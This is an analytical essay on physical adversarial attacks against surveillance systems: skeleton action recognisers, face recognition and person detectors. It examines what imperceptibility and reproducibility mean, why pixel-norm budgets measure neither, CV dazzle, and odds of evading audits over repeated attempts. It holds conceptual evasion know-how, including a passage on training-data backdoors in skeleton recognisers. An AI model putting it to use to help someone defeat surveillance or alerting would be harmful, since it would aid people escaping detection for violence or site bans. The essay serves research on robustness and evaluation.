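# Imperceptibility and reproducibility of physical adversarial examples in surveillance

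## How surveillance models are fooled and how perturbations are usually measured

A physical adversarial example is a change to a real scene that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer about the camera's footage. The change may be a pattern on a shirt or a pair of glasses, a flickering lamp, or the way a person moves. Researchers have built such attacks against models that detect people in video, track them from frame to frame, recognise their faces and classify their actions. Much of the method comes from earlier work on still images, in which attackers altered stored files by amounts too small to see. Researchers still measure many attacks in the units used in that work. For camera operators, the practical questions are whether people would notice the attack and whether a person could carry it out on site.

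### From camera to alert

A surveillance system is a chain of components, each working on the output of the one before. A person detector draws a box around every person in a camera frame, and a tracker links the boxes across frames so that each person keeps one identity number. A recogniser then outputs a name based on the face, or an action label based on the sequence of movements. If that output meets a preset rule, the software raises an alert and a human operator reviews the footage.

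*From Skeletons to Semantics* (Sethupathy, Dumka and Schagen, 2026) describes a working demonstrator of such a chain, which engineers at the consultancy Sopra Steria built to detect violence in public places. It runs on a single computer next to the camera. The first model finds the people in each frame and estimates 17 body points for each of them, and a tracker assigns the points to individuals. Once the system has 100 frames of one person, another model estimates depth and turns the flat points into a 3D skeleton. About once a second, a classifier then gives a probability to each of 60 or 120 actions. The system raises a danger alert when the probabilities for punching or slapping, kicking and pushing add up to more than 0.3, and a lower-level warning when the total for a second group, which includes throwing, staggering and falling down, exceeds 0.5. The operator sees the alert in a list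 and can open the saved clip. The whole process takes about 2.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent filling the 100-frame buffer.

Other systems run several recognisers side by side. The one in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) handles faces, number plates, fire, weapons and actions at once, and checks each detector's output over time before counting it as an event. A single wrong frame may therefore have no consequence. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) organise their survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, around this idea, arguing that hiding a person from the detector in one frame achieves little if the tracker recovers the person's identity later. They also separate the failures by stage. A missed detection can suppress an alarm, whereas a corrupted tracker may swap two people's identities or follow someone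 who is not there. Where a system pairs visible-light with thermal cameras, success against one sensor is weak evidence that an attack will fool the pair.

Some newer surveillance systems add a vision-language model, which processes images and text together and can describe a scene in words. Sethupathy and colleagues ran one with 35 billion parameters on the same computer. It needed about 5.5 seconds per result, so they propose running it only on moments that the faster skeleton chain flags. It would add context that a skeleton lacks, such as whether a hand holds a weapon or a phone. But a kick that the skeleton chain misses would then never reach the vision-language model.

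### The vocabulary of attacks

Definitions of an adversarial example vary. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines it broadly as any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The narrower definition presupposes an original that the model handled correctly, so researchers can measure the perturbation, which is the difference between the altered input and the original.

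An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard surveillance example, in which a person kicks someone in view of a camera and the model labels the movement "drinking water". An attacker who only wanted to disable recognition could accept any label other than kicking.

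Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about its internals. A black-box attacker may still be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs, or may compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the real one. In grey-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the model's architecture but not its parameters. Zheng and colleagues assume white-box access. They defend this as a cautious assumption, and add that action recognition is likely to run on local devices, so an attacker could obtain the parameters from a device of the same kind.

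Papers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model errs in the way the attacker intended. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. On Kinetics-400, a dataset with 400 classes of action, the attack by Zheng and colleagues succeeded every time against the HCN recogniser when any wrong label counted as success. With the same settings but a chosen target label, the rate was 67.2%. The attacker's knowledge of the model matters even more. Altered actions that always fooled the HCN model used to compute them fooled a second HCN model in 24.7% of cases and a recogniser of a different design in 16.2%.

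The success rate is usually computed from the classifier's labels, but a security team cares about alerts. The Sopra Steria demonstrator adds up probabilities, so a clip that its classifier labels "drinking water" with probability 0.6 would still trigger the danger alert if the remaining 0.4 fell on kicking. An attack's success rate against the recogniser is therefore a rough, sometimes loose, upper bound on its success against the whole system.

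### Norms and budgets

A model receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel's brightness (or three per pixel in colour), which researchers often scale to run from 0 to 1. In this section, $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered image and $\delta = x' - x$ is the perturbation, with $\delta_i$ the change in the $i$-th number. A norm measures the overall size of these changes as a single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists the three most widely used norms in the field.

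The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, however many others change as well:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i \lvert \delta_i \rvert$$

The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, if one thinks of each image as a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has numbers:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L0 norm counts how many numbers differ at all and ignores by how much:

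$$\lVert \delta \rVert_0 = \text{the number of } i \text{ for which } \delta_i \neq 0$$

For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels here, so that a pixel counts once even if all three of its colour values change.

The three norms can rank the same changes differently. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white gives an L0, L2 and L-infinity of 1. Brightening all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives an L0 of 10,000 and an L-infinity of 0.01, but the L2 is still 1. The L2 norm is therefore the same for a single conspicuous dot and a faint change in brightness across the whole image.

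A norm budget is a cap on one of these measures, usually written $\lVert \delta \rVert_p \leq \epsilon$, where $p$ names the norm and $\epsilon$ is the limit. The attacker searches for a perturbation within this cap that makes the model give a wrong answer. With white-box access, the attacker can compute whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would push the model closer to an error. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, shifts the pixels slightly in the harmful direction, brings the perturbation back within the budget if it exceeds the limit, and repeats. Under an L-infinity budget, this means reducing any change larger than $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. The Carlini and Wagner attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that produces the chosen label.

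Early image research had understandable reasons for adopting such budgets. Attacks on machine learning are older than the deep networks now used in vision (researchers showed in 2004 that altered messages could get past simple spam filters), but a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues shaped later work on images. They changed correctly classified pictures so slightly that people could typically see no difference, yet the network's answer changed. The result was surprising because the changes were so small. As Gilmer and colleagues recount, many later papers assumed that an attacker must be stealthy and used norms to approximate human perception. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made a large image classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody can see.

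Norms were also practical. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so the gradient methods used to train a network can also be used to attack it, and a shared limit on perturbation size let researchers compare attacks and defences. Carlini and Wagner warned that no distance metric measures perceived similarity perfectly, and chose their three largely because existing work already used them. An inspector may still notice a change with a small norm, and the change may be impossible to produce in front of a camera.

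### Altering the file and altering the scene

A digital attack edits the image, video or other data after the camera has recorded it. The attacker needs access to the stored data or the connection that carries it, but can then set every pixel exactly. A physical attack changes the scene before the camera records it, so it requires no access to the computer system. The attacker has less control over the pixels, however, because the air, the lens and the camera's own processing all affect the image.

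The perturbation then needs a physical carrier. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando et al., 2023) reviews attacks that use T-shirts against person detectors, posters against trackers, glasses against face recognition and a flickering LED against action recognition. It also lists the obstacles to these attacks. Printing loses fine detail, lighting changes, cloth and bodies bend, and the person's distance and angle to the camera shift with every step. A site may also have several cameras with different lenses and resolutions, and the system may combine face and gait to identify the same person.

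For these reasons, Nguyen and colleagues hold that imperceptible digital patterns usually fail in the physical world, and that physical attacks therefore use patterns people can see. Some perturbations do still work after being printed and photographed. In the best-known early experiment, Kurakin and colleagues (2016) printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and fed the photographs to an image classifier, which still got a large fraction of them wrong. But the printed sheets were flat and still, and the person holding the phone chose the shot. These conditions were much easier for the attack than those of a surveillance camera watching a moving person across a station hall.

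### Skeleton actions

Some attacks use the body's own movement as the carrier, so they need no object. They target recognisers whose input is a skeleton action rather than the picture. A skeleton action records a movement as the 3D positions of body joints in successive frames. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, joint $i$ in frame $\tau$ has the coordinates $(x_i^\tau, y_i^\tau, z_i^\tau)$, and an action is the set of these coordinates over all joints and frames. The same norms apply to these coordinates as to pixel values.

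Most of this work uses NTU RGB+D, a dataset from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *NTU RGB+D*, recorded 40 people performing 60 kinds of action with Microsoft's Kinect v2, a sensor that measures depth as well as colour. They collected 56,880 samples from 80 camera viewpoints. Each frame holds the positions of 25 joints, from the base of the spine to the thumbs and the tips of the hands. Linking each joint except the base of the spine to a neighbour nearer the base gives 24 bones. Bone lengths are calculated from the joint positions rather than stored, so an edit can stretch an arm without breaking the format.

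The dataset has two standard tests. The cross-subject test uses 20 people for training and the other 20 for testing, and the cross-view test reserves all recordings from one of the three cameras for testing. *NTU RGB+D 120* (Liu, Shahroudy and colleagues, 2019) later doubled the collection to 114,480 samples and 120 actions, with 106 people and the same 25 joints.

Surveillance researchers like the skeleton format for several reasons. The action list includes punching, kicking, pushing and falling down, which security teams want to know about. The data are compact, with 25 joints making 75 numbers per frame, compared with more than six million for a colour frame at NTU RGB+D's resolution. Background clutter matters less than in ordinary video. Sethupathy and colleagues also consider skeletons better for privacy because they show no face or clothing. They acknowledge that a skeleton classifier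 has trouble separating dancing from fighting, and that their system sometimes mistook a shadow for a second person.

The dataset also differs from the output of a working surveillance camera in ways that matter for any attack tested on it. Shahroudy and colleagues recorded only indoors because of the sensor's limits, and their Kinect measured depth directly, which an ordinary surveillance camera does not do. The Sopra Steria system has to estimate depth from 17 two-dimensional points and then fill in joints it never observed, such as the thumbs, from neighbouring joints. A perturbation that moves a thumb in an NTU file would have no counterpart in that system. Zheng and colleagues computed their perturbations on recorded files of this kind, but the threat they describe is a person moving under a surveillance camera. To connect the two, they require imperceptibility, meaning that human inspectors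 do not notice the manipulation, and reproducibility, meaning that a real person can carry out the attack repeatedly in front of the camera.

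## Who inspects the footage and who must carry out the attack

Zheng and colleagues require attacks to be imperceptible because people may review the footage afterwards. Even an automated surveillance system needs people to check from time to time that it works, and a checker may eventually open a clip that the model mislabelled. The checker will probably blame the model if the movement looks ordinary, but may wonder what the person was doing if it looks strange.

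The argument is plausible because the models make many mistakes even without an attack. On unaltered NTU recordings, the two recognisers that Zheng and colleagues attacked mislabel between about one action in 20 and one in seven, depending on the model and the test. Someone checking the footage therefore has little reason to suspect an attack when they see one more error.

They also require the attack to be reproducible, because an altered skeleton action is only a list of joint coordinates until a person can move that way in front of a working system. They describe this requirement as specific to their scenario, although a printed shirt or a flickering lamp must also work in front of a real camera. They derive limits on bone lengths, joint angles and speeds from imperceptibility and reproducibility together.

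### What hiding the manipulation is worth

In the paper's example, the model classifies a kick as "drinking water". Imperceptibility hides the manipulation, but anyone who watches the clip still sees a kick because the altered movement closely resembles the original. A smaller perturbation makes it more certain that they will see a kick.

The actor still benefits when the system raises no alert, because nobody intervenes during the kick. In a system like the Sopra Steria demonstrator, where the operator works from a list of alerts, a human may never see the clip. If an auditor finds it weeks later, the actor may have to answer for the kick. But the engineers record a model error and nobody looks for altered movements, so the actor or an accomplice can use the same method again.

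These gains disappear when people learn of the act in another way. An operator watching the live feed sees the kick whatever label the model gives it. A victim can report it, and staff will then find the footage by time and place rather than by label. Gilmer and colleagues describe a similar case with traffic cameras. Some researchers had suggested that a driver might alter a licence plate so that the software misreads it. But people can review the photographs, and anyone who wrongly receives a ticket can contest it, so the misreading would achieve little except to make a person check the photograph.

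Attackers gain far more from hiding the manipulation when the act itself looks innocent. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of people who are banned from a site and want to get any one member inside. Cameras compare faces with a list of banned people. Guards patrol the entrances, but they don't know the faces on the list and only check that visitors keep their faces uncovered and behave normally. A banned person walking through the gate looks like any other visitor, so if the recogniser fails and the person's appearance raises no suspicion, the guards have no other reason to stop them.

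To judge a claimed attack, it therefore helps to ask whether an untrained viewer could recognise the offence from the footage alone. Such a viewer could recognise a kick, so imperceptibility delays detection and keeps the method reusable. It can conceal the whole offence when the offence is a banned person's presence in a crowd.

### Four kinds of inspector

A real site has several inspectors who see different things, but Zheng and colleagues consider only one, the person who periodically checks the system.

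| Inspector | What they see | What they can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Live operator | Camera feeds, and the images or clips attached to alerts | In face recognition, a stored photograph; otherwise only experience |
| Later auditor | Stored footage, sometimes with the model's labels | Other footage from the same camera |
| Bystander or guard | The actor in person, from several sides | Other people at the scene |
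| Engineer | Joint positions drawn as stick figures, and the model's outputs | Other recordings of the same action; the original only if the attacker edited a stored file |

One of these inspectors can notice an attack that another misses. Skeletons show no clothing, so an engineer who looks only at them would miss a bizarre costume that every bystander noticed. The same engineer might spot a trembling elbow that nobody at the station would see. If the attacker edited the skeleton file after recording, the engineer may also find that it no longer matches the video. A physical attack leaves no such mismatch, because the camera recorded what the actor did.

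A site's rules determine who inspects the footage. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) governs a pilot in one of the force's divisions. When the software finds a possible match, it shows the operator the scanned face next to the watchlist photograph, and an officer decides whether to approach the person. This inspection is demanding, but it happens only after an alert. If the system misses someone, the software deletes the biometric data immediately and nobody compares the two faces. The force normally keeps the ordinary video from the camera mast for up to 31 days. It must hold a debrief within the same period, and its register of deployments counts true and false alerts, so a person the system missed would appear in neither count.

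Someone who evades recognition under these rules mainly has to worry about officers on the spot. Impersonation is harder. At a checkpoint that admits only people on a list, the attacker must make the system return someone else's name. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a guard may have instructions to compare the photograph the system returns with the person at the gate. They expect such an attacker to prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which could fool both the guard and the software, to glasses that fool only the software.

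The guard can compare the footage with the stored photograph, but that photograph shows a person on another day and in other light. In attack research, the original is the same scene without the perturbation, and in a physical attack that scene never took place. The actor kicks only once, in the altered way, so the guard has no recording of an unaltered kick for comparison.

### Two senses of imperceptibility

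*Hide and Seek* (2022), a study of how well attacks on image models escape human attention, defines stealth according to what the inspector can compare the image with. Its participants play auditors who label images as benign or suspicious. Some auditors can see the altered image next to its original, others can consult unaltered images from the same dataset, and the rest have no reference. When the original is available, an attack is stealthy if the auditor cannot see the perturbation. In the other two conditions, the image only has to look consistent with what the auditor expects of a normal one.

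The word "imperceptible" therefore covers two claims. Paired imperceptibility means a viewer cannot tell the altered input from its original. Inconspicuousness means the altered input does not look odd on its own. Zheng and colleagues define imperceptibility in the paired sense, but the checker in their argument has no original to compare with and can judge only whether the movement looks odd.

Paired imperceptibility and inconspicuousness do not guarantee each other. If someone wore a carnival costume with a few recoloured threads through a station, no viewer could tell it from the unaltered costume, but people would stare. A plain grey coat would attract no attention, even though it is easy to tell from the blue one its owner wore yesterday. Paired imperceptibility ensures inconspicuousness only when the original was itself inconspicuous. The altered kick looks like a normal kick, which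 may attract plenty of attention for other reasons.

Attacks that use clothing or accessories can rarely be imperceptible in the paired sense, because they rely on visible patterns. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes patterns that cover whole garments, including some designed to look natural. Such a garment may pass as ordinary clothing, but people could still tell it apart from the shirt it replaced.

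Inconspicuousness is also harder to define. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* that physical attacks are typically meant to be unsuspicious even if people can see them, and that no universal notion of "unsuspicious" exists. They propose dividing an image into a foreground that draws the eye and a background that does not, and allowing much larger changes in the background as long as they do not attract attention. An actor whose body or clothing carries the perturbation would gain little from that allowance, since inspectors usually look at the person.

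Gilmer and colleagues observe that whether people notice a difference depends on how long they have to decide and whether they have a reason to look for one. An operator watching dozens of screens and an investigator replaying one clip can reach opposite conclusions about the same footage. Location also matters, since a mask that goes unnoticed at a carnival would stand out in a bank. A claim that an attack is inconspicuous should therefore specify who inspects the footage and where the attack takes place.

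### CV dazzle

CV dazzle, short for computer vision dazzle, is a style of make-up and hair design that hides a face from software but makes it more noticeable to people. The artist Adam Harvey writes in *CV Dazzle* that he created it in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. The name comes from the bold patterns of First World War ship camouflage. Harvey designed the early looks to disrupt the arrangement of light and dark areas that the Viola-Jones face detector, then widely used, relied on to find faces. If a system cannot detect a face, it cannot go on to recognise it. Harvey tested five looks on still photographs against four versions of the detector. Four looks blocked every version, and the fifth blocked three.

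On the thesis page, Harvey describes the style as camouflage to computers and "decoration to humans", and did not try to hide the wearer from people. The writer Robinson Meyer wore CV dazzle in Washington and, according to NHPR, became the centre of attention. One Foot Tsunami's *CV Dazzle* (2014) quotes Meyer's conclusion that what hides a face from computers makes its wearer "glaringly obvious to other humans". The make-up fails both senses of imperceptibility. Someone making a public point about surveillance may not mind the attention, but a banned person approaching a guarded gate would be worse off than with no make-up.

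Even much plainer attempts at evasion can draw attention. In 2019 the Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition in Romford, east London. The Independent's *Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera* reports witness accounts that officers stopped several people who had covered their faces or pulled up their hoods. One man pulled his jumper over his chin and walked past with his head down. A plain-clothes officer followed him, other officers stopped him, and he received a £90 fine after an argument. The police said he had been acting suspiciously, but a campaigner at the scene disagreed. On either account, officers in the street noticed him without help from the software.

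CV dazzle also shows that an attack can stop being reproducible. A person can apply the same make-up again, but the result depends on the light and the detector. Harvey tested the early looks on photographs with roughly the pose and lighting of a passport picture, and warns that overhead light would change the outcome. Security systems abandoned the Viola-Jones detector between about 2013 and 2016, and Harvey has advised against the first five looks since 2016. Two newer looks, from 2020, target neural networks. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, argues that without serious testing there is no reason to trust the garments now on sale, and that even a tested garment may stop working when the software changes.

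### Attackers who do not need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or system in which an attacker would need a perturbed input that people could not distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example.

Attacks differ in what the attacker is free to submit. Under the strictest rules, the attacker receives a random input and may alter it only in ways that no human can detect. Looser rules require only that the content survives, that the input looks real to a human, or that it delivers some payload, as a spam email must deliver its advertisement. The loosest rules allow any input. A banned group trying to pass a guarded gate, for example, has to look like real visitors with uncovered faces, but could wear anything if there were no guards.

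The kick fits the payload category best. The actor has to hit the victim but has no recorded kick to imitate, so the actor can use any kick that the model misclassifies, even one quite unlike the researchers' original recording. Paired imperceptibility therefore rules out options that a real attacker would have. Some people who wear anti-recognition clothing also want others to see it. A commentator whom Schneier quotes calls such fashion a visible sign of resistance, even when the designs do not work perfectly.

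The objection shows that not every attack must be imperceptible, but it is a weaker argument against treating imperceptibility as an advantage. Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may stay in use longer before anyone detects it. Zheng and colleagues expect the same benefits when a checker blames the system. How much these benefits matter depends on the site. A grotesque mask may be a serious threat at an unattended door at night, but it is hardly a threat at a staffed entrance that the same person must pass every working day.

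Paired imperceptibility remains useful as a laboratory test, because researchers have the original to compare against. If the original looks ordinary and viewers cannot tell the two apart, the altered version looks ordinary too. But an attack that viewers can easily tell from its original may still go unnoticed on site. Research has partly moved in the direction that Gilmer and colleagues wanted. *SoK* (2024), which reviews what attackers know and can do, finds that work on adversarial examples has recently extended to inputs that only need to look unsuspicious or carry certain content. It adds that there is still no well-established mathematical framework for simulating how people perceive images.

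### Repeated attempts

The advantage of going unnoticed grows with the number of attempts. Suppose that auditors review a randomly chosen share $r$ of all clips, and that a reviewer who opens an altered clip spots the manipulation with probability $d$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that nobody notices any of $n$ attempts is

$$P = (1 - rd)^n$$

Suppose auditors review 2% of clips and spot the manipulation 90% of the time. A single attempt then goes unnoticed with probability $1 - 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.982$, and fifty attempts all go unnoticed with probability $0.982^{50}$, or about 40%. By the 39th attempt, an auditor is more likely than not to have noticed at least one.

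Suppose the attacker makes the manipulation much harder to see, so that reviewers spot it only 10% of the time. For a single attempt, the chance of going unnoticed rises from 98.2% to 99.8%, which hardly justifies the effort. Over fifty attempts, the chance of never being noticed rises from about 40% to about 90%. An attacker who needs to get past the cameras only once can therefore largely ignore this kind of audit, unlike one who must pass them every day.

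A reviewer who opens the clip sees the kick, however well the actor has hidden the manipulation. If auditors review 2% of clips, the chance that they see none of fifty kicks is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%, and no improvement in the attack can raise it. This limit does not apply to a banned visitor whose manipulation is perfectly hidden.

The value of $r$ should be the proportion of clips without alerts that somebody still looks at, because many sites concentrate their reviews on alerts and a successful attack produces none. This proportion may be far below 2%. However, one discovery can expose earlier attempts. An auditor who notices a strange jacket can search for it in all the footage the site still retains, and a conspicuous carrier makes that search easy.

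All of this assumes that the attack works every time. Reproducibility can matter more than imperceptibility. If each attempt independently has a 95% chance of fooling the model, the chance that all fifty succeed is about 8%. At 99% it is about 61%. A failed attempt also has worse consequences than an unlucky audit, because it alerts a live operator while the actor is still in view. The actor can rehearse at home against a copy of the model, but cannot test the attack on the site's own camera, lighting and software without risking detection.

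Researchers disagree about whether anyone can meet this standard by moving their body. *Towards Physical World Backdoor Attacks against Skeleton Action Recognition* (2024) says that earlier adversarial attacks on skeleton recognisers were confined to digital scenarios and ineffective in physical ones. It therefore proposes that the attacker add a small amount of altered data to the model's training set, so that the model learns to give a chosen answer whenever a particular trigger movement appears. The paper reports that this method worked on actions recorded with a Kinect v2 camera. The actor has to perform a movement chosen in advance, but does not have to reproduce a set of tiny deviations joint by joint. However, the attacker needs access to the training data, which the attack of Zheng and colleagues does not require.

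## Why a pixel budget measures neither requirement

Papers on adversarial examples often report a small norm budget, but keeping a perturbation within that budget is neither sufficient nor necessary for it to be imperceptible or reproducible. Some perturbations within the budget are noticeable, and some can't be performed by a person, so a small budget doesn't show that an attack meets either requirement. Other perturbations meet a requirement but exceed the budget, and a defender who protects a model only against perturbations within the budget leaves these out.

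The L-infinity, L2 and L0 norms depend only on the sizes of the changes to individual pixels. Shuffling the changes among the pixels or reversing their signs leaves all three norms the same. But the position and direction of a change affect whether an inspector notices it and whether an actor can produce it.

### A faint change everywhere and a strong change on a shirt

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that these run from 0 to 1 and that an attacker raises or lowers every one of them by 8/255, or about 0.03. The L2 norm of the perturbation is

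$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2$$

Now suppose that the attacker leaves 95% of the image alone and changes the numbers in the remaining 5% by 0.5 each. This patch contains about 7,526 numbers, so

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2 = 0.5\sqrt{7{,}526} \approx 43.4$$

The patch is more than three times as large as the faint change by the L2 norm and about 16 times as large by the L-infinity norm. Yet an actor could wear the patch, because a square of about 50 by 50 pixels is a realistic size for an accessory. According to *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), the printed glasses that Mahmood Sharif and others used to attack face recognition cover about 6% of an image of the size used here.

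Nobody could wear the faint change, because it alters the floor, the far wall and every passer-by. It also requires each pixel to change in its own computed direction. An ordinary lamp could brighten the wall, but it could not brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour. The patch is smaller under the L0 norm because it changes 5% of the pixels instead of all of them. But an L0 budget of 5% would also allow changes to the same number of pixels scattered across the ceiling.

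The norms are an equally poor measure of how the patch looks. If the actor's shirt is mid-grey, with every value at 0.5, adding 0.5 everywhere makes it white. Adding 0.5 to half of its pixels and subtracting 0.5 from the rest can turn it into a black-and-white speckle. The two changes have identical norms, but only the speckled shirt is likely to attract attention.

Spreading a perturbation over the whole image helps an attacker keep it small, but a physical attacker controls only a small part of the scene. Li, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks*, illustrated this conflict with a digital attack on a face recogniser. Using the same attacker photograph and target identity throughout, they allowed changes first in the whole image, then only in the left half, then only in the top left quarter. Each restriction markedly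 increased the noise needed for success, and the pattern became visible. They also found it much harder to compute a single perturbation that worked across different face poses, which a person walking past a camera would need.

### What people see within the budget

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a small Lp distance between two images guarantees that they look alike. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to assign 25 thumbnail images to one of ten categories. One group saw unaltered images, another saw versions altered to fool only the model, and a third saw versions altered to fool both the model and people. In each study, the two kinds of altered image were about equally far from the originals in the norm under test.

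| Norm and size of the change | Images | Correct labels, unaltered | Altered to fool the model | Altered to fool model and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, between 4% and 5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | Small colour photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | Small colour photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result is clearest for the digits. A member of the team edited them by hand in a drawing program, changing as few pixels as possible, until a digit looked like a different one. A few well-placed strokes are enough, but changing the same number of pixels elsewhere did not reduce people's accuracy.

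Labelling is an indirect test of imperceptibility. If people think an altered image shows a different object, the change is certainly visible, but they may also label an image correctly while noticing that something is wrong with it. For example, they would still recognise a person covered in coloured noise as a person. The study therefore probably understates how often people would notice the changes. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that inconspicuousness is a separate question, and give the example of airport security staff looking for disguised travellers.

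Their budgets were also large. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the 8/255 of the example above, and an L2 limit of 6 on such small photographs allows a typical change of about 0.11 per number. They concede that a lower threshold might suffice, although attacks might then fail to fool the model.

Other work suggests that lower budgets do not reliably hide a change either. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis on hidden marks in images, includes an example in which a limit of 4/255 leaves a visible pattern in flat regions such as sea or sky. Li and colleagues judged the noise in their face images easy to see once its root-mean-square size passed about 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a root-mean-square size of 8 on that scale. Neither finding comes from a viewer study, but surveillance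 footage often shows plain walls and floors, which have little texture to hide noise.

Two images can look alike even when the norm of the difference between them is large. Sharif and colleagues point to earlier attacks that slightly shifted and rotated photographs of a dog and a horse. Each photograph consisted of 3,072 numbers, and the shift changed at least 3,010 of them, some by 0.87 or more, but the pictures still looked much the same. A surveillance camera moving slightly in the wind has a similar effect. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an L-infinity norm of 240/255, close to the maximum. Noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation of that size each left a photograph of a rose hip recognisable, but another perturbation of the same size turned it into an image of something else.

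The norms can rank such changes in the wrong order. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a handwritten digit that is closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself under both the L0 and L2 norms.

Researchers have proposed measures closer to human vision, but these have similar gaps. Structural similarity, for example, compares local patterns in two images and gives identical images a score of 1. When Sharif and colleagues swapped the faces of the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig in a photograph, the result scored 0.95 against the original. Adding mild noise instead gave a score of 0.87. By this measure, replacing a person's face is a smaller change than adding mild noise, which would be the wrong ranking at a security gate. Other measures use neural networks to estimate similarity, but Muthukumar and colleagues note that attackers can fool those networks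 too. Their own alternative measures how far a change moves an image towards examples of another class, so it addresses whether the correct label changes rather than whether anyone notices.

### Two centimetres at the wrist

The same problem arises when the perturbation is a movement. Suppose an actor's forearm is 25 cm long and an attacker edits the recording so that the wrist is 2 cm from its original position in every frame. The example ignores the hand, which moves with the wrist. If the forearm lies along one coordinate axis and a sideways shift is along another, the first three edits in this table have the same L-infinity, L2 and L0 norms.

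| Edit | L2 norm in one frame | Change in forearm length | Turn of the forearm | Speed added between frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist 2 cm outward along the bone, held there | 2 cm | 8% | none | none |
| Wrist 2 cm to one side, held there | 2 cm | 0.3% | 4.6° | none |
| Wrist 2 cm to alternate sides in successive frames | 2 cm | 0.3% | 4.6° to either side | 1.2 m/s |
| Whole body 1 m to one side, held there | 5 m | none | none | none |

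Moving the wrist 2 cm outward lengthens the forearm from 25 to 27 cm, which no actor can reproduce. Moving it 2 cm sideways gives a length of $\sqrt{25^2 + 2^2} \approx 25.08$ cm, and the actor could reach that position by turning the arm $\arctan(2/25)$, or about 4.6 degrees.

At 30 frames a second, the alternating edit moves the wrist 4 cm between consecutive frames, which adds 1.2 metres per second of jitter. A smooth movement through these positions would swing the arm back and forth 15 times a second and require accelerations well over ten times that of gravity. An actor could not perform it, and an engineer looking at the stick figure would see the arm tremble. Yet over a clip of 100 frames, the alternating edit and the steady sideways edit both have an L2 norm of 20 cm, because they differ only in the signs of the changes.

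Zheng and colleagues typically allow bone lengths to change by 1% to 3%, joint angles by roughly 6 to 12 degrees, and speeds by no more than about 10%. The outward edit breaks the bone-length limit. The alternating edit breaks the speed limit in any ordinary movement, since a wrist travelling at 1 m/s could gain or lose only 0.1 m/s. The steady sideways edit stays within all three limits at the elbow and forearm. They also tried an attack that minimised the L2 norm. Its perturbations were smaller than those of their own attack but distorted bone lengths more than twice as much.

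The last row of the table shows that a small norm is not necessary for either requirement. If the actor stands one metre to the left, all 25 joints move by a metre, and the L2 norm in each frame is 250 times that of the wrist edits. Anyone can do this repeatedly, and no inspector would find it strange. The shift may not fool a recogniser, since some subtract the body's position before classifying the movement, but a small budget would exclude it before it was tested.

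### Constraints on the real object

Computer security researchers had already met this problem with malicious software. The input to a classifier of phone apps is a list of each app's features, such as the permissions it requests. An attacker can easily compute which features to change, but then has to build a working app with the changed features. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of feature lists the feature space. They argue that anyone designing an attack on real objects should explicitly state four constraints.

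- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can actually make. For the actor who kicks someone, these are movements that a human body can perform.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered object must still do its job. A malicious app must still steal the data, and the kick must still land.
- **Plausibility**, which they also call inconspicuousness, means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
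- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the attack survives automatic steps before classification, such as image compression or the smoothing of joint positions over time.

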